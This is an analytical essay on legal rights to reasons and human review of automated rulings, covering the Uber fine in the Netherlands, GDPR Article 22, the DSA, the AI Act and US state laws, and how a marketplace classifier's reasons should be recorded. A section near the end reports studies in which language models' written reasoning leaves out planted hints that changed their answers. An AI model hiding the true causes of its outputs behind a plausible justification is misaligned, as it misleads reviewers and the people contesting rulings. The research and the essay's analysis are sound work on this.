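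According to CNIL, the Dutch authority classed Uber's temporary blocks for fraud and its temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings as automated decisions because no human took part in them. It considered the effects significant because a blocked driver can't take rides or earn money from them. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* reports that the authority also found Uber hadn't properly told drivers that software was making the decisions. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" with such major consequences. Sterling dates the events to 2018–2022, while DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) gives 2020–2022.

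Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a human reviewed every permanent account closure for fraud, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It added that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension.

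The figure of 126 covers one ground in one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it is a poor guide to how many drivers the software blocked over the whole period. The number of people affected matters mainly for the size of the fine, since deciding about one driver unlawfully is already a breach. The facts about the permanent closures are genuinely disputed. But even if Uber wins that dispute, the temporary blocks remain, and the case may then depend on whether losing access for a short time is "similarly significant". The lower court's 2021 view of a brief suspension would help Uber on that point, but a driver who lives on each week's fares would have a strong argument that even a short block is significant.

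An automated block is still an automated decision if a person reviews it afterwards. That review is one of the safeguards Uber would have to provide if one of Article 22's exceptions applied. The same would apply to the lamp firm's marketplace if it published labels automatically and reviewed them only when sellers complained.

Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* cites the authority as saying that Uber has already appealed. The case is likely to take a long time. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn such fines after years of litigation, and Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that three earlier Dutch fines against the company are also unresolved. The drivers receive nothing from the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them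 obtain their data, says it is preparing a class action for compensation.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

While the Dutch authority was finishing its case, EU lawmakers were negotiating over Article 22, on which it relied. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which a controller may take them. Since the Court of Justice already reads Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, this rewording might have changed little in court.

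The more important change was to the contract exception. A decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A marketplace would no longer have to show that human reviewers couldn't make the decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at the civil-society network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could then become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it.

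However, the Commission did not propose changing the paragraph on safeguards. The proposal would have made it easier for the marketplace to automate its labels, but a labelled seller could still have demanded human intervention and contested the decision.

The Council of the EU, in which the governments of the member states negotiate, first rejected the change. The first draft of its position was the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* lists the amendment to Article 22 and the recital explaining it (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation) among the deletions. In March, EDRi welcomed the removal in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) but still called on lawmakers to reject the whole package.

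But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft of 21 May, rewrites Article 22 to restore the deleted "right not to be subject" and keeps human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest. Its recital 38 still retains the Commission's main point, that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. The recital adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. Under this test the marketplace would compare one classifier with another and could leave human reviewers out of the comparison. Recitals aren't binding in the way that articles are, but courts use them to interpret words like "necessary".

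Two more drafts followed on 3 September and 2 October, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, an article about a different clause in the package. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in the press release *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* summarises the agreed changes, from cookie banners to the reporting of data breaches, without mentioning Article 22. The May wording may still be there, since a news summary could easily omit a small change to one article. Anyone planning around the contract exception can check the wording of the position in Council document 14756/26.

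None of these versions is law. In late October 2026 the European Parliament had yet to adopt its position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Parliament and Council must then agree on a single text. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* still described the package as a proposal on 10 November 2026. Companies must still comply with the original Article 22, which the Dutch authority applied to Uber.

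### When the rule-taker is a company or an AI agent

The owner of the lamp firm has had all these rights so far because she trades under her own name. If she forms a limited company and the marketplace labels the company, her position becomes much weaker. The GDPR protects natural persons, and its preamble excludes data about legal persons, such as a company's name and contact details. In *Schecke* (2010), a case about farm subsidies, the Court of Justice accepted that a legal person could invoke data protection insofar as its official title identifies a human being. A company named after its owner might therefore have an argument, but one called Bright Lamps Ltd probably would not.

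An AI agent is not a natural person either, so it has no rights under Article 22, however harshly a ruling treats it. But a ruling on the agent can still be a decision about a human. In *Nowak* (2017), which concerned a candidate's exam script, the Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Suppose the marketplace attaches the label to "seller agent 4471" and its own register shows that the agent works for the owner of a one-woman business. The label then affects her through data linked to her, much as it would if it bore her name. The results would probably look like this, assuming that the classifier rules without human involvement and that buyers rely on the label:

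| Who or what the marketplace labels | Who is hurt | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A sole trader, by name | The owner, who loses her income | Yes |
| An agent that the marketplace can trace to a sole trader | The owner, who loses her income | Probably |
| A limited company with one owner | The owner, through the company | Uncertain, probably not |
| A large company's agent | The company | No |
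| A large company's agent, with a named employee as its operator | The employee, if the label costs them work | Possibly, for the employee |

In the last row, the employee has no contract with the marketplace, so the marketplace couldn't use the contract exception for a decision about them. It would need a law authorising the decision or the employee's explicit consent. A marketplace that publishes the names of the people who operate agents could therefore take on duties it wouldn't have if it labelled only the agents.

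The label also reaches many parties, and a buyer's agent may see only "seller agent 4471: deceptive advertiser", with no way to find out who is behind it. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, the Council wants to clarify when such pseudonymous data is personal, in line with a ruling that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. The buyers' agents might then have no duties to the owner under the GDPR, and she would have to turn to the marketplace. *SCHUFA* would then matter a great deal to her, because it puts the duty on the party that issued the label and can trace it to her.

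These limits produce odd results when a marketplace labels the wrong party. If an impostor's agent copies the sole trader's storefront and the marketplace labels her for the agent's listings, the false label is personal data about her, so she can demand its correction as well as use her rights under Article 22. If the marketplace makes the same mistake about Bright Lamps Ltd, the company has no such rights under the GDPR and must rely on its contract or other laws.

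## What rights to reasons and review do other laws give?

A company that the GDPR doesn't protect may still have rights under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) (DSA), which regulates marketplaces, social networks and other services that host what their users post. The DSA protects everyone who uses such a service, including companies, and its duties apply whether or not personal data is involved. It has applied in full since February 2024 and comes closer than any other law in force to regulating conduct classification at scale.

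### Reasons and complaints under the DSA

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies when a service removes or demotes a user's content, stops payments, or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The service must send the user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction starts. According to an article on the legal-news site Mondaq, the service must send this statement however it reached the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to automated decisions. The statement must disclose any part automated tools played in the decision.

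Suppose the marketplace pushes Bright Lamps Ltd's listings down its search results. A proper statement of reasons would say how long the demotion lasts, which countries it affects, and that software both detected the listings and ruled on them. It would cite the shipping file, which shows lamps leaving four days after each order, and say which clause of the seller terms this breaks and why. It would also explain how to challenge the ruling. The DSA requires reasons precise enough for an effective challenge, and from these the owner would know to look at the depot scans.

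Under the DSA, services owe no statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mainly means spam from bots and fake accounts. An honest AI agent that posts hundreds of listings could look like a spammer. If the marketplace mistook it for one, the company would not receive the statement that could help it show the mistake.

Under Article 20 of the DSA, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. According to the text on Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the platform must give reasons for its decision on each complaint and, if the complaint is well-founded, reverse its original decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not take "solely on the basis of automated means". A classifier can still make the original decision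 alone. The DSA does not specify how closely staff must supervise. A platform might claim to comply if one employee oversaw a model that answered a thousand complaints a day, though it would be hard to say that a human had decided any of them.

A user can also take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms and normally have 90 days to decide. The platform generally pays the fee but does not have to follow the decision. Articles 20 and 21 do not apply to small platforms, which must still give statements of reasons.

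The DSA may not cover the label itself. Article 17 concerns restrictions that the service imposes, and the DSA's list of restrictions doesn't plainly include a warning label. In the original example, the marketplace publishes the label "deceptive advertiser" but leaves the listings in place, and buyers' agents act on the label. *SCHUFA* held the issuer of a score responsible when others relied heavily on it, but that judgment interprets the GDPR. The labelled company could argue that the label reduces its visibility, especially if buyers' agents use it to filter search results. If that argument fails, a marketplace could avoid the DSA's duty to give reasons by publishing labels and letting others penalise the companies.

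### Meta's appeal form

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it announced its provisional view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The platforms did not let users give reasons or evidence for their appeals, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

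Such a form gives reviewers nothing they can use to correct a false record. Meta has now agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The European Commission made these promises legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*), so users may have to wait until the end of March 2027. Three files would be enough for a dispute over a few parcels, but might not be enough for a seller accused on the basis of a year's shipments.

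Meta avoided a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*. Because the case ended with commitments from Meta, the Commission never issued a final decision that the old form broke the law. Other platforms know what the Commission expects, but they could still dispute in court that Article 20 requires it. The Commission is continuing other parts of its investigation into Meta, including the part on deceptive advertisements.

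### The AI Act and the United Kingdom

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. This might prevent some wrong decisions, but Article 14 doesn't give the people affected a right to have their own cases reviewed.

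Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right only to an explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the final choice. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, as quoted in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* (Douglas, 2025). High-risk systems include those used for hiring, managing workers, scoring credit and granting public benefits. A ride-hailing driver could plausibly claim to be covered, but a marketplace seller probably couldn't.

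These provisions have little practical effect yet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), an article in a legal directory, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so people are unlikely to benefit from it before December 2027.

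Explanations may also be hard to give. Mondaq reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority published a draft on the right to an explanation in April 2026. The draft suggests that an organisation using an opaque language model may find it practically impossible to make automated decisions lawfully. Mondaq calls this one of the strictest positions so far and thinks organisations can at least explain the data, policies, model version and controls they used.

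The United Kingdom has instead loosened its rules on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), organisations may now make fully automated decisions in more circumstances, except with especially sensitive data. A British marketplace would no longer have to show that automation was necessary for its contract with a seller trading under her own name. It would still have to tell her about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asked.

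These safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define the phrase in detail, but lets ministers do so by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. For recruitment, the draft advises caution about letting software make final decisions rather than just analyse candidates' data. The regulator also expects employers to explain how candidates can challenge a decision and request human review, and thinks a link to another company's privacy policy is unlikely to be enough.

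### Colorado's right to human review

The most detailed statutory definition of human review is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026. The act replaced the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce scores, classifications or similar output about an individual. People gain rights when such output "materially influences" a decision against them in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services.

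Within 30 days the company must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the law applied to the lamp seller, she could correct the dispatch dates but would need a review to change the label derived from them.

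The reviewer must be trained for the job and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the system's purpose, limitations and inputs, and the main factors behind its output. Looking at primary evidence is especially useful when a record is misleading. Someone reading the courier's log, instead of the summary "left after four days", might notice that the first scan took place at a depot.

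Draft rules published in August 2026 would go further. The law firm Duane Morris summarises them as requiring, where feasible, a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Companies would have to protect reviewers from retaliation and pressure from management, and reviewers could not use automated decision-making technology. Reviewers could apparently still use a tool that only summarises the file, because the statute's definition of the technology excludes such tools.

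A company would have to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible, and give reasons specific to the evidence. If it refused a review as commercially unreasonable, it would have to prove this with evidence on matters such as cost, the harm done and the availability of qualified reviewers. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) adds that people should receive the principal reasons for the outcome, which the statute's 30-day notice does not expressly require. According to the law firm Seyfarth, people could also see their own scores and classifications in a form they can understand.

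How many people would get these rights depends on what counts as material influence. Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out two tests. Suppose hiring software recommends rejecting an applicant, and a manager reads both the recommendation and the application before rejecting her. Both tests initially presume that the software influenced the result. Under the stricter test, the recommendation counts unless its effect was trivial. The employer would need to show, for instance, that the manager recorded a view before seeing it. Under the looser test, it would be enough that the manager had the authority and knowledge to decide, and independently analysed substantial other information that supported the rejection. The applicant would then have no right to a review, even if the manager's judgement was poor.

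Neither test would help the lamp seller, because the law excludes content moderation and activities related to fraud prevention. It also covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. If Uber blocked an independent contractor's account for suspected fraud, the driver would therefore probably have no right to review in Colorado, although the Dutch authority treated similar blocks as breaches of the GDPR.

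These rights may be unenforceable when they take effect. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation first. According to Legal 500, the US Department of Justice joined a federal lawsuit against the original Colorado law in April 2026. On 27 April the court approved an agreed order that stops the attorney general from investigating or prosecuting violations of that law or its replacement. The order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to request one.

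Colorado had scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October, and Legal 500 described the rulemaking as still under way on 10 November. The attorney general must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027. If he adopts them that day, the plaintiff will have until 29 January to file, and the ruling will come later. A company that refuses a review in early January would be breaking a valid law but would apparently face no enforcement for the refusal, even after the order expires.

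### California's appeal in place of an opt-out

California's privacy agency has adopted rules under the state's consumer privacy act for technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making on matters such as work, housing, education, finance and health care. Companies must tell people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached its result, and in general let people opt out. Companies already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

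A company can avoid the general opt-out by letting people appeal to a human. The reviewer must understand the output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The company must also let people submit supporting information, which Meta's old form didn't allow.

Appeals are usually cheaper for a company than a separate human process for everyone who opts out, because people who got what they wanted have no reason to appeal. But a person who can only appeal can't avoid the automated decision, and may lose a job or a flat while the appeal is pending. Appeals also help only people who suspect a mistake and are willing to complain. Unlike a general right to opt out, though, they direct human attention to the cases where an error has hurt someone.

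Another exception covers some decisions about hiring and allocating work. The duties to notify and explain still apply, and according to Mondaq, the exception lapses if the technology discriminates or assesses things unrelated to the job. Unlike Colorado, California includes independent contractors, so a driver suspended by software there could probably either opt out or appeal.

### Two meanings of "meaningful"

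The laws differ in what they require at each stage. The entries for Colorado include its draft rules.

| Law | What triggers the right | Reasons owed | Who reviews | Time limit | Power to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Service restricts a user's content, payments or account | Facts, rule, how it applies, use of automation | Platform, under qualified staff; then an outside body | None fixed for the platform; usually 90 days for the outside body | Platform must reverse if the complaint is well founded; outside body's decision isn't binding |
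| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | Role of the system, main elements of the decision | Nobody | None fixed | None |
| UK data protection law | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | A person at the organisation | One month, or up to three | Person can contest; no duty to reverse |
| Colorado | Technology materially influences an adverse decision in a listed field | Role of the technology, principal reasons | Trained person, independent where feasible | 45 days | Reviewer can override |
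| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a listed field | How the technology reached its result | Person who understands the output, if the company offers an appeal | 45 days, or up to 90 | Reviewer can change the decision |

Apart from the AI Act's right to an explanation, each law provides for some human role after a challenge, but most leave the review with the organisation that made the decision. Only the DSA offers an outside reviewer, and only the DSA expressly requires the organisation to reverse a decision when a complaint is justified. Colorado and California require a reviewer who has the power to change the result, but do not expressly require the reviewer to use it. If the reviewer sees a mistake and still upholds the decision, the person has little recourse under these provisions.

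Under the GDPR, the UK Act and California's rules, meaningful human involvement in a decision helps determine whether the special rights apply. Colorado instead lets a person request meaningful human review after a decision, including one that a human made with the software's help.

The difference matters when humans repeat the machine's mistake. Suppose the 61 reviewers from the earlier example read the whole shipping file, including the misdated depot scans, and find against the lamp seller just as the classifier did. She would lose her right to contest the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, although she could still ask for the false data to be corrected. If the marketplace had restricted her listings, the DSA would give her the same statement of reasons and right to complain as before. Mondaq reads Colorado's law as covering decisions even after genuine human review. That would hold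 under the stricter draft test, but the looser one would exclude many of those decisions.

A threshold based on human involvement gives companies a reason to put competent people in charge from the start, which might prevent more errors than later appeals would. But companies may instead hire people who only appear to decide. Colorado's definition is the best of these at ruling that out, because it covers the evidence a reviewer examines as well as their authority. A record of which documents a reviewer opened is harder to fake than authority written into a job description.

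### Rulings that involve no personal data

Bright Lamps Ltd would have no right to human review in the UK, Colorado or California, because those laws protect individuals and cover only the processing of personal data. The AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't expressly depend on personal data, but the uses it covers mostly concern individuals. The DSA gives the company its best chance of review, but only if the marketplace itself restricts the company's listings, payments or account.

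Even the DSA is written for cases where the party issuing the ruling also hosts the content. Hadfield's proposed Model Specification Institution would answer queries from AI agents without hosting anyone's listings or accounts. If it classified a company's agent as a rule-breaker, and other companies' agents then refused to deal with it, no hosting service would have restricted anything, and the ruling might not involve personal data. None of these laws would clearly require the institution to give reasons or reconsider, so any such duty would have to come from its own rules or its contracts with members.

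## What reasons should a classifier give, and can a language model's reasons be trusted?

Reasons help a person contest a ruling only if she can find the mistake in them. Mostowy (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2022) argues that the right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR therefore includes a right to have the decision explained afterwards. Similarly, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, says that when an online hiring test shows the employer more detailed results than the candidate, the candidate will find it hard, if not impossible, to argue against the results she can't see.

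### What a statement of reasons should contain

A statement of reasons should name the rule, state the facts the classifier relied on, explain how the rule applies to those facts, and show what would have changed the result. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires roughly the first three, and the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the last may sometimes be enough by itself. Here is a poor statement to the owner of the lamp firm:

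> Our systems found that your listing may contain information that could mislead buyers. We use advanced AI to keep the marketplace safe and fair for everyone. Please read our seller policies.

This could accompany almost any ruling the marketplace makes about a listing. An Amsterdam court held in 2024 that words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), an article on a marketing news site. A good statement, with invented details, would look more like this:

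> Listing 12, "Brass desk lamp, dispatched within 24 hours", breaks clause 4 of the seller terms, which says a listing must not mislead buyers about the product, its price or its delivery. We relied on the courier's file for March, which covers 40 orders for this lamp and shows that the courier first scanned each parcel four days after the order. We have no other record of when the parcels left you. We read "dispatched" as "handed to the courier" and treated the first scan as the time of the handover. On that basis, the promise was untrue for all 40 orders. Our software would have permitted the listing if the first scans had come within 24 hours of the orders. No employee checked this ruling. You can challenge it by sending us evidence about the handover, such as collection receipts.

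The sentence about the first scan is the most useful because it reveals an assumption that the owner knows is false. If the classifier had read "dispatched" as "delivered", the third paragraph would have shown that instead. If the owner thinks the rule is bad, she knows which clause to ask the marketplace to change. If an impostor posted listing 12, the listing number should help her find out.

A statement this long may discourage some people. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes the Dutch authority's solution of splitting the explanation into layers. People first see the decision, its consequences, the most relevant data and their rights, and can then click through to the details. Putting the rights at the top makes sense because nearly two in five of the 1,480 Dutch residents the authority surveyed didn't know they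 could ask for human intervention.

To write the sentence about what would have changed the result, the marketplace should change only the scan dates in the file and run the classifier again, rather than ask the model. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the marketplace should run each version several times. If the classifier returns "forbidden" in 20 of 20 runs on the original file and 1 of 20 on the altered one, the dates decided the result. If the counts are 12 and 9, the ruling was close to a coin toss, and the marketplace should tell the owner that too.

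### Justifications and causes

The Dutch authority cites the case of a Finnish man whose loan application a computer rejected. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The lender could presumably have given him an accurate justification, for instance that his score fell below its threshold, without revealing the part that his sex and language played.

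A justification is an argument that people can check against the rule and the evidence. A causal account describes what caused the classifier's output. The good statement to the lamp firm is mainly a justification, and only its sentence about what would have changed the result is causal.

A reviewer can assess a justification on appeal without knowing how the classifier reached its decision. She checks whether the statement describes clause 4 correctly, whether the courier's file is right about the handover, and whether the conclusion follows. Similarly, a judge may reach a decision on a hunch and find the legal argument later, and a higher court can still examine the argument.

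An auditor checking for bias needs to know what caused the classifier's rulings. Suppose the classifier forbids the lamp firm's listing but permits the same listing, with the same shipping dates, from a famous brand. Its argument against the lamp firm might be sound, and a reviewer who saw only this case would uphold the ruling. An auditor could find the bias by swapping the seller's name in a few thousand files and counting how many rulings changed. The classifier's written reasons would add little to that count, even if they were well argued.

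Vague rules make this division less clear. If the marketplace never defined "mislead", a capable model can probably write a reasonable argument for either label, and checking the argument won't settle which label is right. The reviewer then has to decide the case herself and treat the model's text as an argument for one side.

Douglas is stricter and would restrict fully automated decisions to models simple enough to trace, such as small decision trees. For more complex models, people can explain outputs only after the fact, using techniques that approximate the model's workings, and he thinks these approximations are too unreliable to use in identifying or overturning unfair decisions. His objection is strong against a lender that gives out approximate causal accounts, but weaker against an appeal over courier receipts, where a reviewer can overturn the ruling without any account of the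 model. His restriction would also be hard to apply to the marketplace, because no small decision tree can determine whether a listing misleads buyers.

### What happens when researchers plant a hint

Many current language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text reliably showed what produced the answer, it would provide the causal account for free. Researchers have tested this by planting an influence that they know about and looking for it in the text:

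1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models with six types of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, someone reading the reasoning would have seen a plausible route to the answer with no sign of the hint.

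*Lie to Me* (2026) repeats this sort of test on newer models from several developers and reports higher rates of faithful reasoning, but the rates depend heavily on the marking method. With Anthropic's Sonnet model as the judge, 69.7% of the reasoning counted as faithful, compared with 82.6% under a combination of text matching and another language model. The two methods differed most on hints that gave someone's opinion (43 percentage points) and hints that appealed to consistency (33 points). The rise from 25% to 70% or 80% is not clear evidence of improvement, because the marking method changed along with the models.

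The study also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale both acknowledged it in 97.8% of their reasoning, but in 3.0% and 5.3% of their answers. A model that has to pick an option has little reason to discuss a hint in its answer, so the gap is not especially worrying in itself. It matters for statements of reasons, however, because a company will probably send the customer the answer and not the reasoning before it.

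The result for GPT-OSS-120B is relevant to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI made by training the gpt-oss models further. If the safeguard model behaves like its parent, its reasoning is much more likely than its conclusion to reveal an improper influence, and a marketplace that stores only the conclusion would lose that evidence. But the further training could have made the reasoning more or less revealing, and a multiple-choice question is very different from a dispute about lamps. Majumdar and colleagues' counts of the rules that gemma4 and qwen3.5 cited don't resolve this uncertainty, because they compare the two models only with each other.

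*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the conclusion that people draw from such tests. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might affect which considerations the model writes down, and those considerations might then lead it to the answer. The text would have helped produce the answer without explaining why the model wrote those considerations. The paper also warns that searching for mentions can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Its experiments used three fairly small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on questions that take several steps to answer, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models in *Lie to Me*.

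Even if this argument is right, it supports relying on the classifier's reasoning in appeals more than in audits. Incomplete reasoning is good enough for the lamp firm's appeal if it led to the ruling. But an auditor who suspects that the classifier favours famous brands is looking for the kind of influence that the written reasoning leaves out.

A marketplace's files will often contain things that act like hints, such as a buyer's angry complaint, which gives an opinion about the right answer, or an earlier flag on the same listing, which could lead the classifier to rule the same way again. The marketplace could test its classifier by adding a baseless complaint to each of 1,000 old files, then counting how many rulings change and how many of the changed rulings mention the complaint. The first count is more important, because if baseless complaints don't change the rulings, there is little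 influence for the stated reasons to leave out.

### The Dutch draft and the replies to it

The Dutch authority's consultation draft on the right to an explanation comes close to ruling out language models. Hogan Lovells dates the 31-page draft to 21 April 2026, and PPC Land dates the consultation to 25 April. Comments closed on 26 May. The final guidance is due later in the year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's notice for a workshop the authority held at a privacy conference in May.

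Under the draft, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions must give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, of the types of data it uses and how much weight they carry overall. A person who asks must also get an explanation of her own case. It must include the data that counted as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm (such as the weight of each factor and any intermediate scores), and the relationship between her data and the outcome.

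A simple model is easy to explain. The authority's example is a formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, so anyone can see how size affects the price. For more complicated models, the draft discusses techniques that estimate how much each factor contributed, and comparisons that show which different data would have changed the result. It cites a study that found none of these techniques complete enough yet for the person affected to check the decision, so organisations may have to add information. The authority sees no adequate technique for the most opaque models. Before deploying such a model, an organisation must work out whether it can meet its duty to explain.

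The authority also rejects simply asking a language model to explain itself. If a model answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9, it has given a justification, in the terms used above, but not the causal account the authority wants. For someone contesting the answer, though, "3 times 3 is 9" is a good reason, because she can check it.

The Mondaq article, which is the source of the reading that lawful decisions by an opaque language model may be "practically impossible", also argues that the laws generally don't require companies to reconstruct every computational step perfectly. It suggests that companies can also describe how they validated the model and what human review is available. This is a fair answer to a demand for perfection, but most of the items on its list are the same for every customer, so they would fit into the general explanation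 and leave the specific one nearly empty. The lamp firm's owner would learn which version of the model produced the decision against her, but not about the depot scans.

Rerunning the classifier on altered files would fill much of this gap. It would fit the Court of Justice's approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and the marketplace can do it without examining the model's internals. Dutch regulators could still object that one comparison leaves out the other factors, and the draft's warning about incomplete techniques suggests they would. Hogan Lovells treats the consultation as a chance to clarify what is feasible for complex models. The draft isn't binding, and the Court of Justice would ultimately decide whether its requirements go too far. However, the authority that wrote it has already fined Uber several times under the GDPR, so companies operating in the Netherlands have good reason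 to take it seriously. They could also avoid the problem by having people make the decisions, since Article 22 would then not apply.

### The record behind a ruling

Nobody can check a ruling, or run it again, without knowing exactly what went into it. The marketplace should keep at least the following for each one:

| Item | What a reviewer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Input: the listing as it stood, the shipping file and anything else the classifier received | Whether the facts were wrong, and whether a complaint or earlier flag was in the file |
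| Rule text in force that day | Whether the classifier misread the rule, or the rule has since changed |
| Instructions to the model | Whether they added a test that isn't in the published rule |
| Model version and settings, including the cut-off for "forbidden" | Whether the same system gives the same result again |
| Output: the label, any probability and the full reasoning | Whether the statement sent to the firm matches what the classifier produced |

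People could easily overlook the instructions given to the model. Suppose clause 4 only bans misleading listings, but somebody has told the model to treat any seller with a late parcel as deceptive. The lamp firm would then be judged by a rule it never sees. *Case as Judge* also warned that small changes in a policy's phrasing can change the ruling on the same content, so a reviewer who works from this year's tidied-up policy may be testing a different classifier from the one that made the decision.

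Rerunning an old case also requires the old model. If a marketplace rents a model through another company's service, the provider may withdraw it before the appeal is heard. The marketplace can keep its own copy of a downloadable model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Without the old model, a reviewer can still check the justification against the rule and the evidence, but she can no longer find out what would have changed the result.

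Storage costs don't justify failing to keep records. If the marketplace classifies 100,000 actions a day and each record takes 50 kilobytes, a generous allowance for text, six months of records take up less than a terabyte and fit on one ordinary disk. The marketplace should also keep records of "permitted" rulings, because a buyer whose complaint the classifier wrongly rejected needs them just as much. Since the records would contain buyers' names and addresses, the marketplace should delete them once the time for appeals has passed and remove other people's details before sending the lamp firm its file.

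### Do detailed reasons help cheats?

A company that explains its rulings also teaches dishonest sellers how to get around them. If a fraudster learns that the marketplace investigates after three late parcels in a month, he will keep to two. Under the Dutch authority's draft, a concrete and demonstrable risk of manipulation can justify a shorter explanation but never a complete refusal to explain. The organisation must tell the person that it has left something out and why, and that she can complain to the authority or go to court.

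How much harm a reason can do depends on what it reveals. Explaining a rule's text and interpretation usually does little harm. If a seller learns that "dispatched" means handing over the parcel within 24 hours and starts doing so, he is doing what the marketplace wanted. Revealing the evidence in his own case is a bit riskier, because he might persuade a courier to scan empty boxes early. The riskiest thing to reveal is the signals used to choose whom to investigate, such as account age and browsing patterns, because they are often easy to fake once people know about them.

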